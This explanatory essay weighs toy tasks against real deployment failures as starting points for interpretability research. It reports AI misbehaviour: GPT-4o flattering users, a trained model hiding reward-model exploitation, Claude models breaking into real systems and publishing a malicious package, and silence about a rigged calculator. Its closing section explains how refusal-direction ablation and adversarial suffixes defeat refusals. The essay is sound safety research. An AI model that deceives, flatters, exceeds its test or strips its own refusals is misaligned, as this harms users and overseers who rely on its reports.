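# Using real deployment failures to set the agenda for interpretability research

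## Interpretability methods, toy tasks and real failures

Interpretability is AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Most of the models studied are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. They don't write the procedure that the weights carry out, and the product can work without anyone knowing what that procedure is. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the word "mechanistic" for research into the mechanisms behind a network's general abilities. Their standard for understanding such a mechanism is that the knowledge should let people predict the network's behaviour or reach some other concrete goal with the network.

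Many interpretability researchers study toy tasks, small artificial problems for which they can trace the network's solution completely. Others start from failures in working systems, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), flattery, invented facts, biased decisions and attacks on real computers. Researchers disagree about which starting point advances the field more.

### A circuit for addition and a chatbot that flattered

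*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes modular addition as addition on a loop instead of a straight number line. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got the training sums right but most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is known as grokking.

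The researchers then worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. Its middle part uses trigonometric identities to combine the sines and cosines of the two inputs into those of $w_k(a+b)$. The output stage scores every candidate answer $c$ using $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. A single cosine wave would score some wrong answers almost as high, but the network adds waves at five frequencies, which reinforce one another only at the right answer. Performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted these five frequencies and improved slightly when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies.

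Few explanations of a neural network are this complete, but this one covers only one small network trained in one way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes follow-up work in which different training settings produced a different circuit for the same sums.

In the other example, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

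OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Results from the company's standard tests and from a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release. OpenAI based its diagnosis on reward signals, test results and user reactions, not on the model's internal computation.

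Interpretability played no part in fixing a failure on this scale, and the best internal explanation available in 2023 was of a network that nobody relied on. Whether the field would do better to start with failures like OpenAI's depends on what researchers have found when they looked inside failing models, and on whether those findings led to better defences than methods that take less effort.

### From text to activations

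A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next, for the token at position $i$, as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

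Attention (Attn) brings in information from the current and earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream, what one layer computes can remain available to much later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

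Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations vary from text to text, and within a text they vary by layer and position. A claim about "the model's activations" is therefore incomplete without the layer and position. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, took activations from the formatting tokens that a chat system inserts between the user's request and the start of the reply, to see how the model prepares its response.

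Reading the numbers one at a time rarely works. A single number, often called a neuron, may be high for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) uses this example to introduce the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread across many of them. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because the patterns are only almost perpendicular, they interfere a little, but the network can tolerate this because few concepts are relevant at once.

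### Directions, steering, ablation and probes

If a concept corresponds to a direction, there is a cheap way to look for it. Take a set $A$ of prompts that involve the concept and a set $B$ that do not, run the model on both, and subtract the average activations:

$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} x(t), \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t).$$

Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They got one candidate direction for each combination of layer and position, then used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose among them.

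Three operations use the result. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, with a positive $\alpha$ to strengthen the concept and a negative one to weaken it:

$$x' = x + \alpha r.$$

Ablation removes the direction. With $\hat{r} = r/\lVert r\rVert$, the same direction scaled to length one, it subtracts the activation's projection on $\hat{r}$:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}.$$

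A linear probe leaves the model alone and only reads from it. It is a small classifier that turns an activation into a probability that some property is present,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$.

A three-dimensional example illustrates all of this. Suppose the harmful prompts have mean activation $\mu = (3, 2, 2)$ and the harmless ones $\nu = (1, 1, 0)$. Then $r = (2, 1, 2)$, which has length 3, and $\hat{r} = (\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$. The harmful mean lies at 4 along $\hat{r}$, and the harmless mean lies at 1. A simple probe can use $w = \hat{r}$ and put its boundary halfway between the two means, at 2.5, which makes $b = -2.5$.

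| Activation | Coordinates | Component along $\hat{r}$ | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless prompt | (0, 3, 0) | 1 | 0.18 |
| The same, steered with $\alpha = 1$ | (2, 4, 2) | 4 | 0.82 |
| A harmful prompt | (2, 3, 1) | 3 | 0.62 |
| The same, after ablation | (0, 2, −1) | 0 | 0.08 |

Steering has moved the harmless prompt as far along $\hat{r}$ as the average harmful one. Ablation has set the harmful prompt's component along $\hat{r}$ to 0, which is past the harmless average of 1, so an ablated model does not simply treat every request as an ordinary harmless one. Neither operation changes anything at right angles to $\hat{r}$. Real activations have thousands of dimensions instead of three, but the arithmetic is the same.

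An accurate probe shows that a model's activations carry information about a property, but the model may not use that information. Sharkey and colleagues therefore warn that probes detect correlations, not causes. Interventions such as steering and ablation come closer to a causal test because the researcher changes the activations and observes the effect on the model's behavior. All of these methods are limited by the prompts used to develop them. For example, the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that a probe for cats built from biology texts may miss cats as pets or as a metaphor, which the model could represent in other directions.

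### Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders

A direction found by subtraction answers a question that someone already thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder searches without one. It is a second, wider network that encodes an activation $x$ as a long list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In a common version, training minimises

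$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j, \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j d_j, \qquad f_j \ge 0,$$

where each $d_j$ is one feature's direction and $\lambda$ sets the price of using many features at once. The hope is that each feature will have one meaning. Nothing in the formula demands it, and people or other models have to name the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them most. The rebuilt activations also lose a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, after which the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

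Natural language autoencoders replace the list of features with ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover $h$ from $z$ alone. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$, where AR is the reconstructor. Since this target does not require readable prose, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The trained systems recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

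The descriptions are easy to read but partly false. In one case, the tool described a two-line poem as containing a phrase about a white jacket that was not in it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading the output for themes and confirming any finding by another method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise the deeper objection that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does, and that the training objective measures only whether the sentence identifies it.

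Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do have some causal evidence. A description generated from Claude's activations in the middle of a rhyming couplet mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits reach something the model uses, but they think it remains open whether the English words name that thing correctly. This seems right, so the tool is better suited to proposing explanations than to settling them.

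### Toy tasks, planted failures and real failures

Researchers can almost completely check an explanation of how a model does a toy task such as modular addition, because they can test every possible input. But errors on such a task harm no one, and researchers must show separately that their findings apply to larger systems.

Planted failures are closer to the systems people use. Researchers deliberately train a fault into a model, so they know what an investigation should find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had first learned from made-up documents about 52 supposed biases in the scoring systems that rate chatbots' answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with a natural language autoencoder found the underlying motive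 in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data; agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time. These success rates could be calculated only because the researchers knew which fault they had planted. But a planted fault may be represented differently in a network from one that arose by itself, and Anthropic calls the exercise a "toy model of misalignment".

A real failure is unwanted behaviour that nobody planted, either in a system people use or in a test that affected the outside world. The flattering GPT-4o update is one example. Such cases have no confirmed cause against which to check an explanation. OpenAI could say only which changes it believed were responsible.

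Some tests become real failures. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026), the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. Although the prompts described an exercise with no internet access, one model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

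Anthropic then rebuilt the scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the simulated runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the simulation can predict.

Researchers also reproduce real failures in small open models, whose weights anyone can download. When a chatbot repeats a user's false claim, it is hard to tell whether the user swayed it or it would have made the mistake anyway. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built a simplified version of this problem for the open model Qwen3-8B. They showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with the square on a wrong option. If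 the model chose wrongly, they removed the misleading mark and ran it again to see whether the answer changed. The study can therefore check whether the mark caused the mistake, but it uses a quiz instead of a conversation.

Another borderline case comes from testing of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Testers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The testers had planted the faulty tool but not the model's silence about it, so the result is better evidence of natural behaviour than a planted fault would be. It is still not a failure in use, because it happened in a test and affected nobody outside it.

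### Four questions for each case

An explanation of a failure can be correct and leave users no safer. A defence, meaning a change to a model's training, weights, operation or monitoring that makes the failure rarer or easier to catch, has to come out of it somehow. Four questions bring this out:

1. Did the explanation suggest the defence, or come after it?
2. Does the defence work on inputs that played no part in building it?
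3. Does it beat a baseline that ignores the model's internals?
4. Does any product use it?

Order matters because an explanation found after the repair, however accurate, did not contribute to it. The explanation came first in the case of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared in the reply. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

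Anything built from a few hundred prompts needs to be tested on new inputs. Arditi and colleagues made sure that none of the instructions used to find their refusal direction reappeared in the evaluation. That guards against memorised examples, but the new prompts still resemble the old ones in style and subject. Prompts from a determined attacker, or from an ordinary user with an unusual problem, may not resemble them.

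Much interpretability work is weak in its comparisons with baselines. Sharkey and colleagues call fair comparison on real tasks the highest standard for an interpretability tool and report that researchers seldom apply it. The baseline is usually a black-box method, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes down. The result can depend on how strong that baseline is. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge, among other things, the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the essay itself. The far more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so anyone who needed the answer in practice could have asked the stronger model without using the activations.

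Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar in their audit of the planted motive. Agents that could search the early training data, which contained the made-up documents, found the answer quickly, and the autoencoder added nothing. Internal methods can still be worth using when a simpler method scores as well. For example, asking a model whether it suspects a test relies on an honest reply, and the question itself may prompt a suspicion the model did not already have. This argument is strongest when there is reason to expect deception, but it still needs evidence that the internal reading is more reliable than the simpler method.

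Use in a product is the hardest of the four to establish from outside, because companies do not publish all their safeguards. The extent of use also varies. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in audits before release, including those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, when a finding can still change the model that ships. Running them on live conversations is harder because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe, which Anthropic considers impractical for every token of a long transcript. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation, so it is a far more plausible candidate for constant monitoring.

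## The case for and against starting from real failures

In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of posts, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper criticised the field for working on toy problems and rarely comparing its tools with other methods. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online debate from the early days of sparse autoencoders, also thought existing work was far from useful and explained little of what models do. But the participant was wary of writing off a new field, since tools can take time to become useful.

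The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic were then trying to explain neural networks completely. Both have since turned to problems whose solutions would be useful sooner. Other researchers think this is a mistake, or at least that too many people are making the same change at once.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why DeepMind's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Complete explanations of large models still seemed out of reach to the team, while partial ones had already helped with safety work. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argues against toy tasks after having done one unusually well himself, as first author of the modular addition study. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

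A focused project at DeepMind starts from a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of future, more capable AI. Researchers can't yet experiment on those future models, so they measure progress with a proxy task, an objective task on today's models. If the goal is to expose an AI that secretly works against its developers, one proxy is an auditing game, a blind search for a planted failure. A proxy is worth using only if success on it would make the researchers more confident that they are closer to the real goal. Projects can also start from curiosity, but the team puts a time limit on these, ideally about two weeks, and then looks for a proxy task on which the new insight helps.

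The team drew this lesson partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had scored them on how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a reduction in error mattered while the error was still well above zero. The team learned more from testing the autoencoders on practical tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing.

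It also recommends trying the simplest tools first, such as prompting, reading a model's written reasoning, steering and probes, and using more complex ones only when those fail. Its main example is Anthropic's use of steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested. Sparse autoencoders did no better than steering at this task.

This approach is not quite the same as starting from real failures. Nanda, Engels and colleagues distinguish it from applied interpretability, which treats a present-day use as the goal. They use present-day tasks to check progress towards something else, and a planted failure can serve as well as a real one if it resembles the problem they expect. However, they hold toy models, very small language models and models with planted faults to a higher standard of proof, because studying something so artificial can easily end up explaining a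 quirk that no other model shares. A real failure avoids that risk, but it can still be a poor proxy if the next generation of models doesn't fail in the same way.

### Judging a finding by the decisions it changes

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a broader test in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call research actionable if it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. The benefit can be better safety, better performance, or a doctor's better sense of when to trust a model's answer.

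They rate work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, so exact instructions score higher than "could inform safety research." Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. For instance, tracing Claude's unexpected Russian to half-translated training examples is a very concrete finding, because the developers know which data to correct. Full validation would require correcting the data and showing that a model trained on it stops switching languages.

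Orgad and colleagues list oversimplified setups among the field's weaknesses. Many studies explain how a model chooses one next token, but people use models to write long answers, and findings about a single token may not apply to them. Orgad and colleagues accept that simple setups are useful as controlled tests, but point out that the rest of machine learning matured by moving from toy problems to realistic ones, under pressure from benchmarks that interpretability mostly lacks. Journals and conferences will publish a new method without any application, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering.

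They also report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. This figure is hard to interpret. People who submit to such a workshop presumably care about practical use, so the rate could be higher elsewhere, but one doubtful reviewer was enough for a paper to be counted.

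### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these work together to produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two main applications are monitoring models for misaligned intentions that they don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

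AI systems now give researchers more misbehaviour to explain, which is one reason for the change. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which features of its situation led it to do so. Its activations are an obvious place to look.

A model's written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what it is doing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also wants to anticipate how its training will affect future models' behavior.

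The team is continuing some basic science on model cognition and on generalization, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. It now studies cognition at several levels of abstraction instead of concentrating on the smallest components.

Anthropic's change of course is good evidence that developers want help with real failures, but much weaker evidence that internal methods can provide it.

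The two companies also work differently. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that Lindsey's team would take an interesting question or odd behaviour and try every available tool until it understood what was happening. The team used objective tasks mainly to check the answer at the end, and Lindsey was wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind researchers considered the team unusually successful, but doubted that most others would do well working so freely.

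### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, replied to the pragmatists in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published in the same month as DeepMind's announcement. Gao compares their methods to finding a bug by printing a few values each time a program runs, which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger lets the programmer look directly at the program's internal state and often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects full understanding of a network to help most when rival explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming.

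A repair that nobody understands can also stop working without warning. Gao compares making such a repair to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting which changes to the model will break it.

Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can write down what they think a feature responds to, replace its real activations with ones predicted from that description, and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also test a circuit, the set of components thought to produce a behaviour, by disabling everything outside it. Every existing technique scores zero on the most demanding tests that Gao's side can devise. Gao concludes that there is plenty of measurable progress left to make, and suggests using weaker tests and tightening them over time. The zero scores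 also suggest that full understanding is far away.

Interpretability research has made progress on small behaviours. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence, but their explanation involved a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, they do this in new models that they train to have few connections, and Gao only guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. The next goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

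A reader replying to the essay questions whether full understanding is possible in principle, because AI models take in much of the world's detail and no human mind can hold all of it. Answering one question at a time does not avoid the problem, because a researcher would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that made the answer wrong. If the aim is only a well-supported answer, the reader sees little difference between ambitious and pragmatic work. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but argues that it is worth attempting because success would be very valuable.

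### Neurons that may already be readable

DeepMind's change of course rests on the belief that complete explanations are far off. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that they may be much closer. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, re-examines the evidence for superposition, the supposed packing of many concepts into fewer neurons. Cammarata helped assemble that evidence while working on InceptionV1, the early image-recognition network with the neuron for both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

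On this view, most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from it. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". After Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

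Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of the units examined have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how strictly one defines a single function, and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

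If it holds, researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them, and they don't need a failure to know where to look. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* also includes replies from sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's percentages, since one can know what each of a million neurons responds to and still not know how they jointly produce a lie.

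In an early practical test, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out single neurons in open models and used them for safety tasks without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours introduced by fine-tuning. Neurons therefore look like a convenient starting point, especially when nobody has labelled examples of the problem, though training a classifier is still usually better for detecting a harm that people can already label.

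### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

Many researchers doubt that anyone can choose the most important work by predicting how it will be used. A commenter on DeepMind's essay, identified only as Richard, asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. David Bau, whose defence of curiosity Orgad and colleagues discuss, argues more modestly that nobody yet knows which interpretability techniques will lead to useful action.

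Some interpretability findings have later led to better models and methods. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts notes that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the design behind most chatbots. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that the token after it will come next. Potts's other examples include a finding about the internal tokens of image models that improved those models. Orgad and colleagues write that an account of MLP layers as a kind of memory came with no specific recommendation but later inspired methods for editing the facts stored in a model.

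These are mostly improvements in what models can do or in how researchers can alter them. None defends against a failure that worries safety researchers, although fact editing could eventually do so. A list of successes also leaves out the curiosity-driven investigations that led nowhere, so it can't show that curiosity is more likely to produce useful results than starting from real failures.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that the objection might be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. Their claim is about what the next researcher should work on. They expect the field already has too much basic science, because people drawn to interpretability tend to enjoy it. They use the two-week limit to decide whether to continue a project, and they allow more time where experiments are slow. Orgad and colleagues also don't ask every study to be useful immediately, but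 they want researchers to keep track of whether any use follows.

Given these concessions, the disagreement is mostly about how much effort each approach should get. DeepMind's researchers admit they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, and neither side has published a count that would settle it. Another commenter replied to Richard that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. That may be true in general, but it doesn't show whether small improvements will solve this particular problem.

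### When the score replaces the explanation

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog essay, applies Goodhart's law to DeepMind's approach. The law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start optimising for it. The essay argues that a team tracking both understanding and task performance will end up pursuing performance, because that is easier to measure. It cites natural language autoencoders as a tool that serves neither goal properly, because they can invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for, and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports DeepMind's change of direction, raises the same concern about proxies.

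DeepMind's researchers had themselves warned that success on a proxy task may not mean progress toward the goal. They imagine a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a badly made test and miss every strategic deception. They advise researchers to look for ways a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal, test on different kinds of data, and replace the proxy when it no longer tracks the goal. They add that a task can measure understanding directly. A researcher who claims to know why a model does something can predict the effect of a particular intervention and then try it.

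This answers the charge that proxy tasks must be shallow, but it relies on researchers being willing to give up a test on which they are doing well. Ambitious research has the same weakness. Reconstruction scores, a measure of progress towards understanding, misled DeepMind's team in 2024, and Gao expects researchers to find flaws in the newer measures too. Real failures offer some protection because users and attackers don't restrict themselves to the cases in a benchmark, but the evidence from these failures tends to arrive after someone has been harmed.

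A related problem arises when developers train a model to satisfy an internal detector. The model may stop the bad behaviour, or it may keep the behaviour but represent it in a way the detector misses. A commenter who supports Gao thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can become. Developers can slow this evasion by using the detector only to choose between versions of a model, which puts less pressure on the model than training against the detector. The commenter hopes that deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause instead, but thinks this might take ten years and a lot of help from AI.

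### Failures that have not happened yet

Gao expects artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to look very different from current models. If so, a detailed account of why a 2025 chatbot flattered its users may be of little use when the stakes are highest. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the original hopes for mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate problems in powerful models that did not yet exist. Waiting for failures means giving up some of that hope.

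Nanda, Engels and colleagues answer that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models fairly closely, at least if they arrive soon. Without that resemblance, almost all experimental safety research loses value, including most current interpretability work. Findings from toy models have to generalize even further. The team therefore thinks it is reasonable to study the most advanced models available, even under uncertainty. They suggest that people who expect a radical change should favour topics that have stayed relevant across several designs, such as superposition. Cammarata's essay makes superposition a weaker example than it was in 2025.

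Test awareness provides some evidence for both sides. Researchers had discussed it for years but, according to the DeepMind team, saw only minor signs of it before 2025. Anyone who drew their agenda entirely from observed failures would have had little reason to prepare for it. But when it disrupted the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers made the tests partly usable again with steering, an existing general tool, without needing a new theory of test awareness.

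Which methods perform best may also change over time. Reading a model's written reasoning takes little effort and often works better than examining its internals. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, as Lindsey fears, an internal method that loses to a black-box baseline today could be needed in a few years. This is a good reason to keep developing internal methods, but they should still be compared with the alternatives, because a probe that performs badly now won't improve just because the alternative gets worse.

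### What each side should expect from the cases

If DeepMind's team is right, useful discoveries about real failures should come mainly from simple tools aimed at one specific behaviour. Researchers should be able to turn these discoveries into defences without explaining much else about the model, and those defences should work better than prompting, ordinary training and text filters. In some cases, researchers should not need the model's activations. Orgad and colleagues would also expect to find a case where internal evidence led a developer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

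Gao's argument implies that many of these defences will be fragile. A direction or probe that works for unknown reasons should fail on unfamiliar attacks, on later models or after training that rewards a model for evading it, and its makers should have trouble predicting when. Defences based on a well-understood mechanism should last longer. Gao's argument would be weaker if partial explanations kept producing durable defences while complete circuits produced none. If Cammarata is right, studies of individual neurons should begin to find causes that probes and sparse autoencoders missed, although they have had little time to do so since October 2026.

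Defenders of unplanned discovery should expect the successful tools to come from research that wasn't aimed at any particular failure. Real failures would then be good for testing tools but not for inventing them. If future failures are as different from present ones as Gao fears, methods developed for jailbreaks and flattery should have contributed little by 2026, when models were attacking real computers.

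## Jailbreaks and the refusal direction

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, crime and other harms. Prompts that get around these refusals are called jailbreaks. Users found many of them by trial and error, for instance by wrapping a request in a role-play, and researchers later gathered some of these handwritten prompts into standard test sets. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search with a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG uses a model's weights to find an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent gibberish that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Some suffixes found on small open models also work on larger commercial ones.

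Jailbreaks were a well-documented failure before anyone could explain them. They are also useful for comparing defences, because researchers can count how often an attack succeeds with and without each defence.

### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues first studied refusal itself, in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the candidate direction that best prevented refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

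For the ablation test, the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token position and gave the models 100 new harmful requests. Models that had refused nearly all of these requests now complied with many. A reply without a stock refusal phrase can still be useless or harmless, so the researchers counted those phrases and also used another model, Llama Guard 2, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. For the addition test, they added the direction at a single layer and gave the models 100 harmless requests, which the models began refusing. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

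These tests show that the direction affects refusal, but they don't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. These possibilities are hard to distinguish with their method, because the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones.

### Why adversarial suffixes work

The same team then tested one adversarial suffix on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strongly active with the random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix suppressed it to about the level of a harmless request.

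The researchers traced this to attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer that each draw information from particular earlier tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was present, they drew on the suffix instead.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the effect on a much larger scale. They optimised 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each on a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the other requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

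To find the mechanism, the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text after it. Blocking attention to the formatting tokens just before the reply almost always made a successful attack fail, and usually did so even when they had already written an agreeable opening for the model. When they instead copied the attention outputs at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

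They measured a suffix's influence with a dominance score. Let $Y_i$ be what token $i$ contributes through attention to the last formatting token at some layer, and let $Y$ be the sum over all tokens. The score of a group of tokens $T$ is

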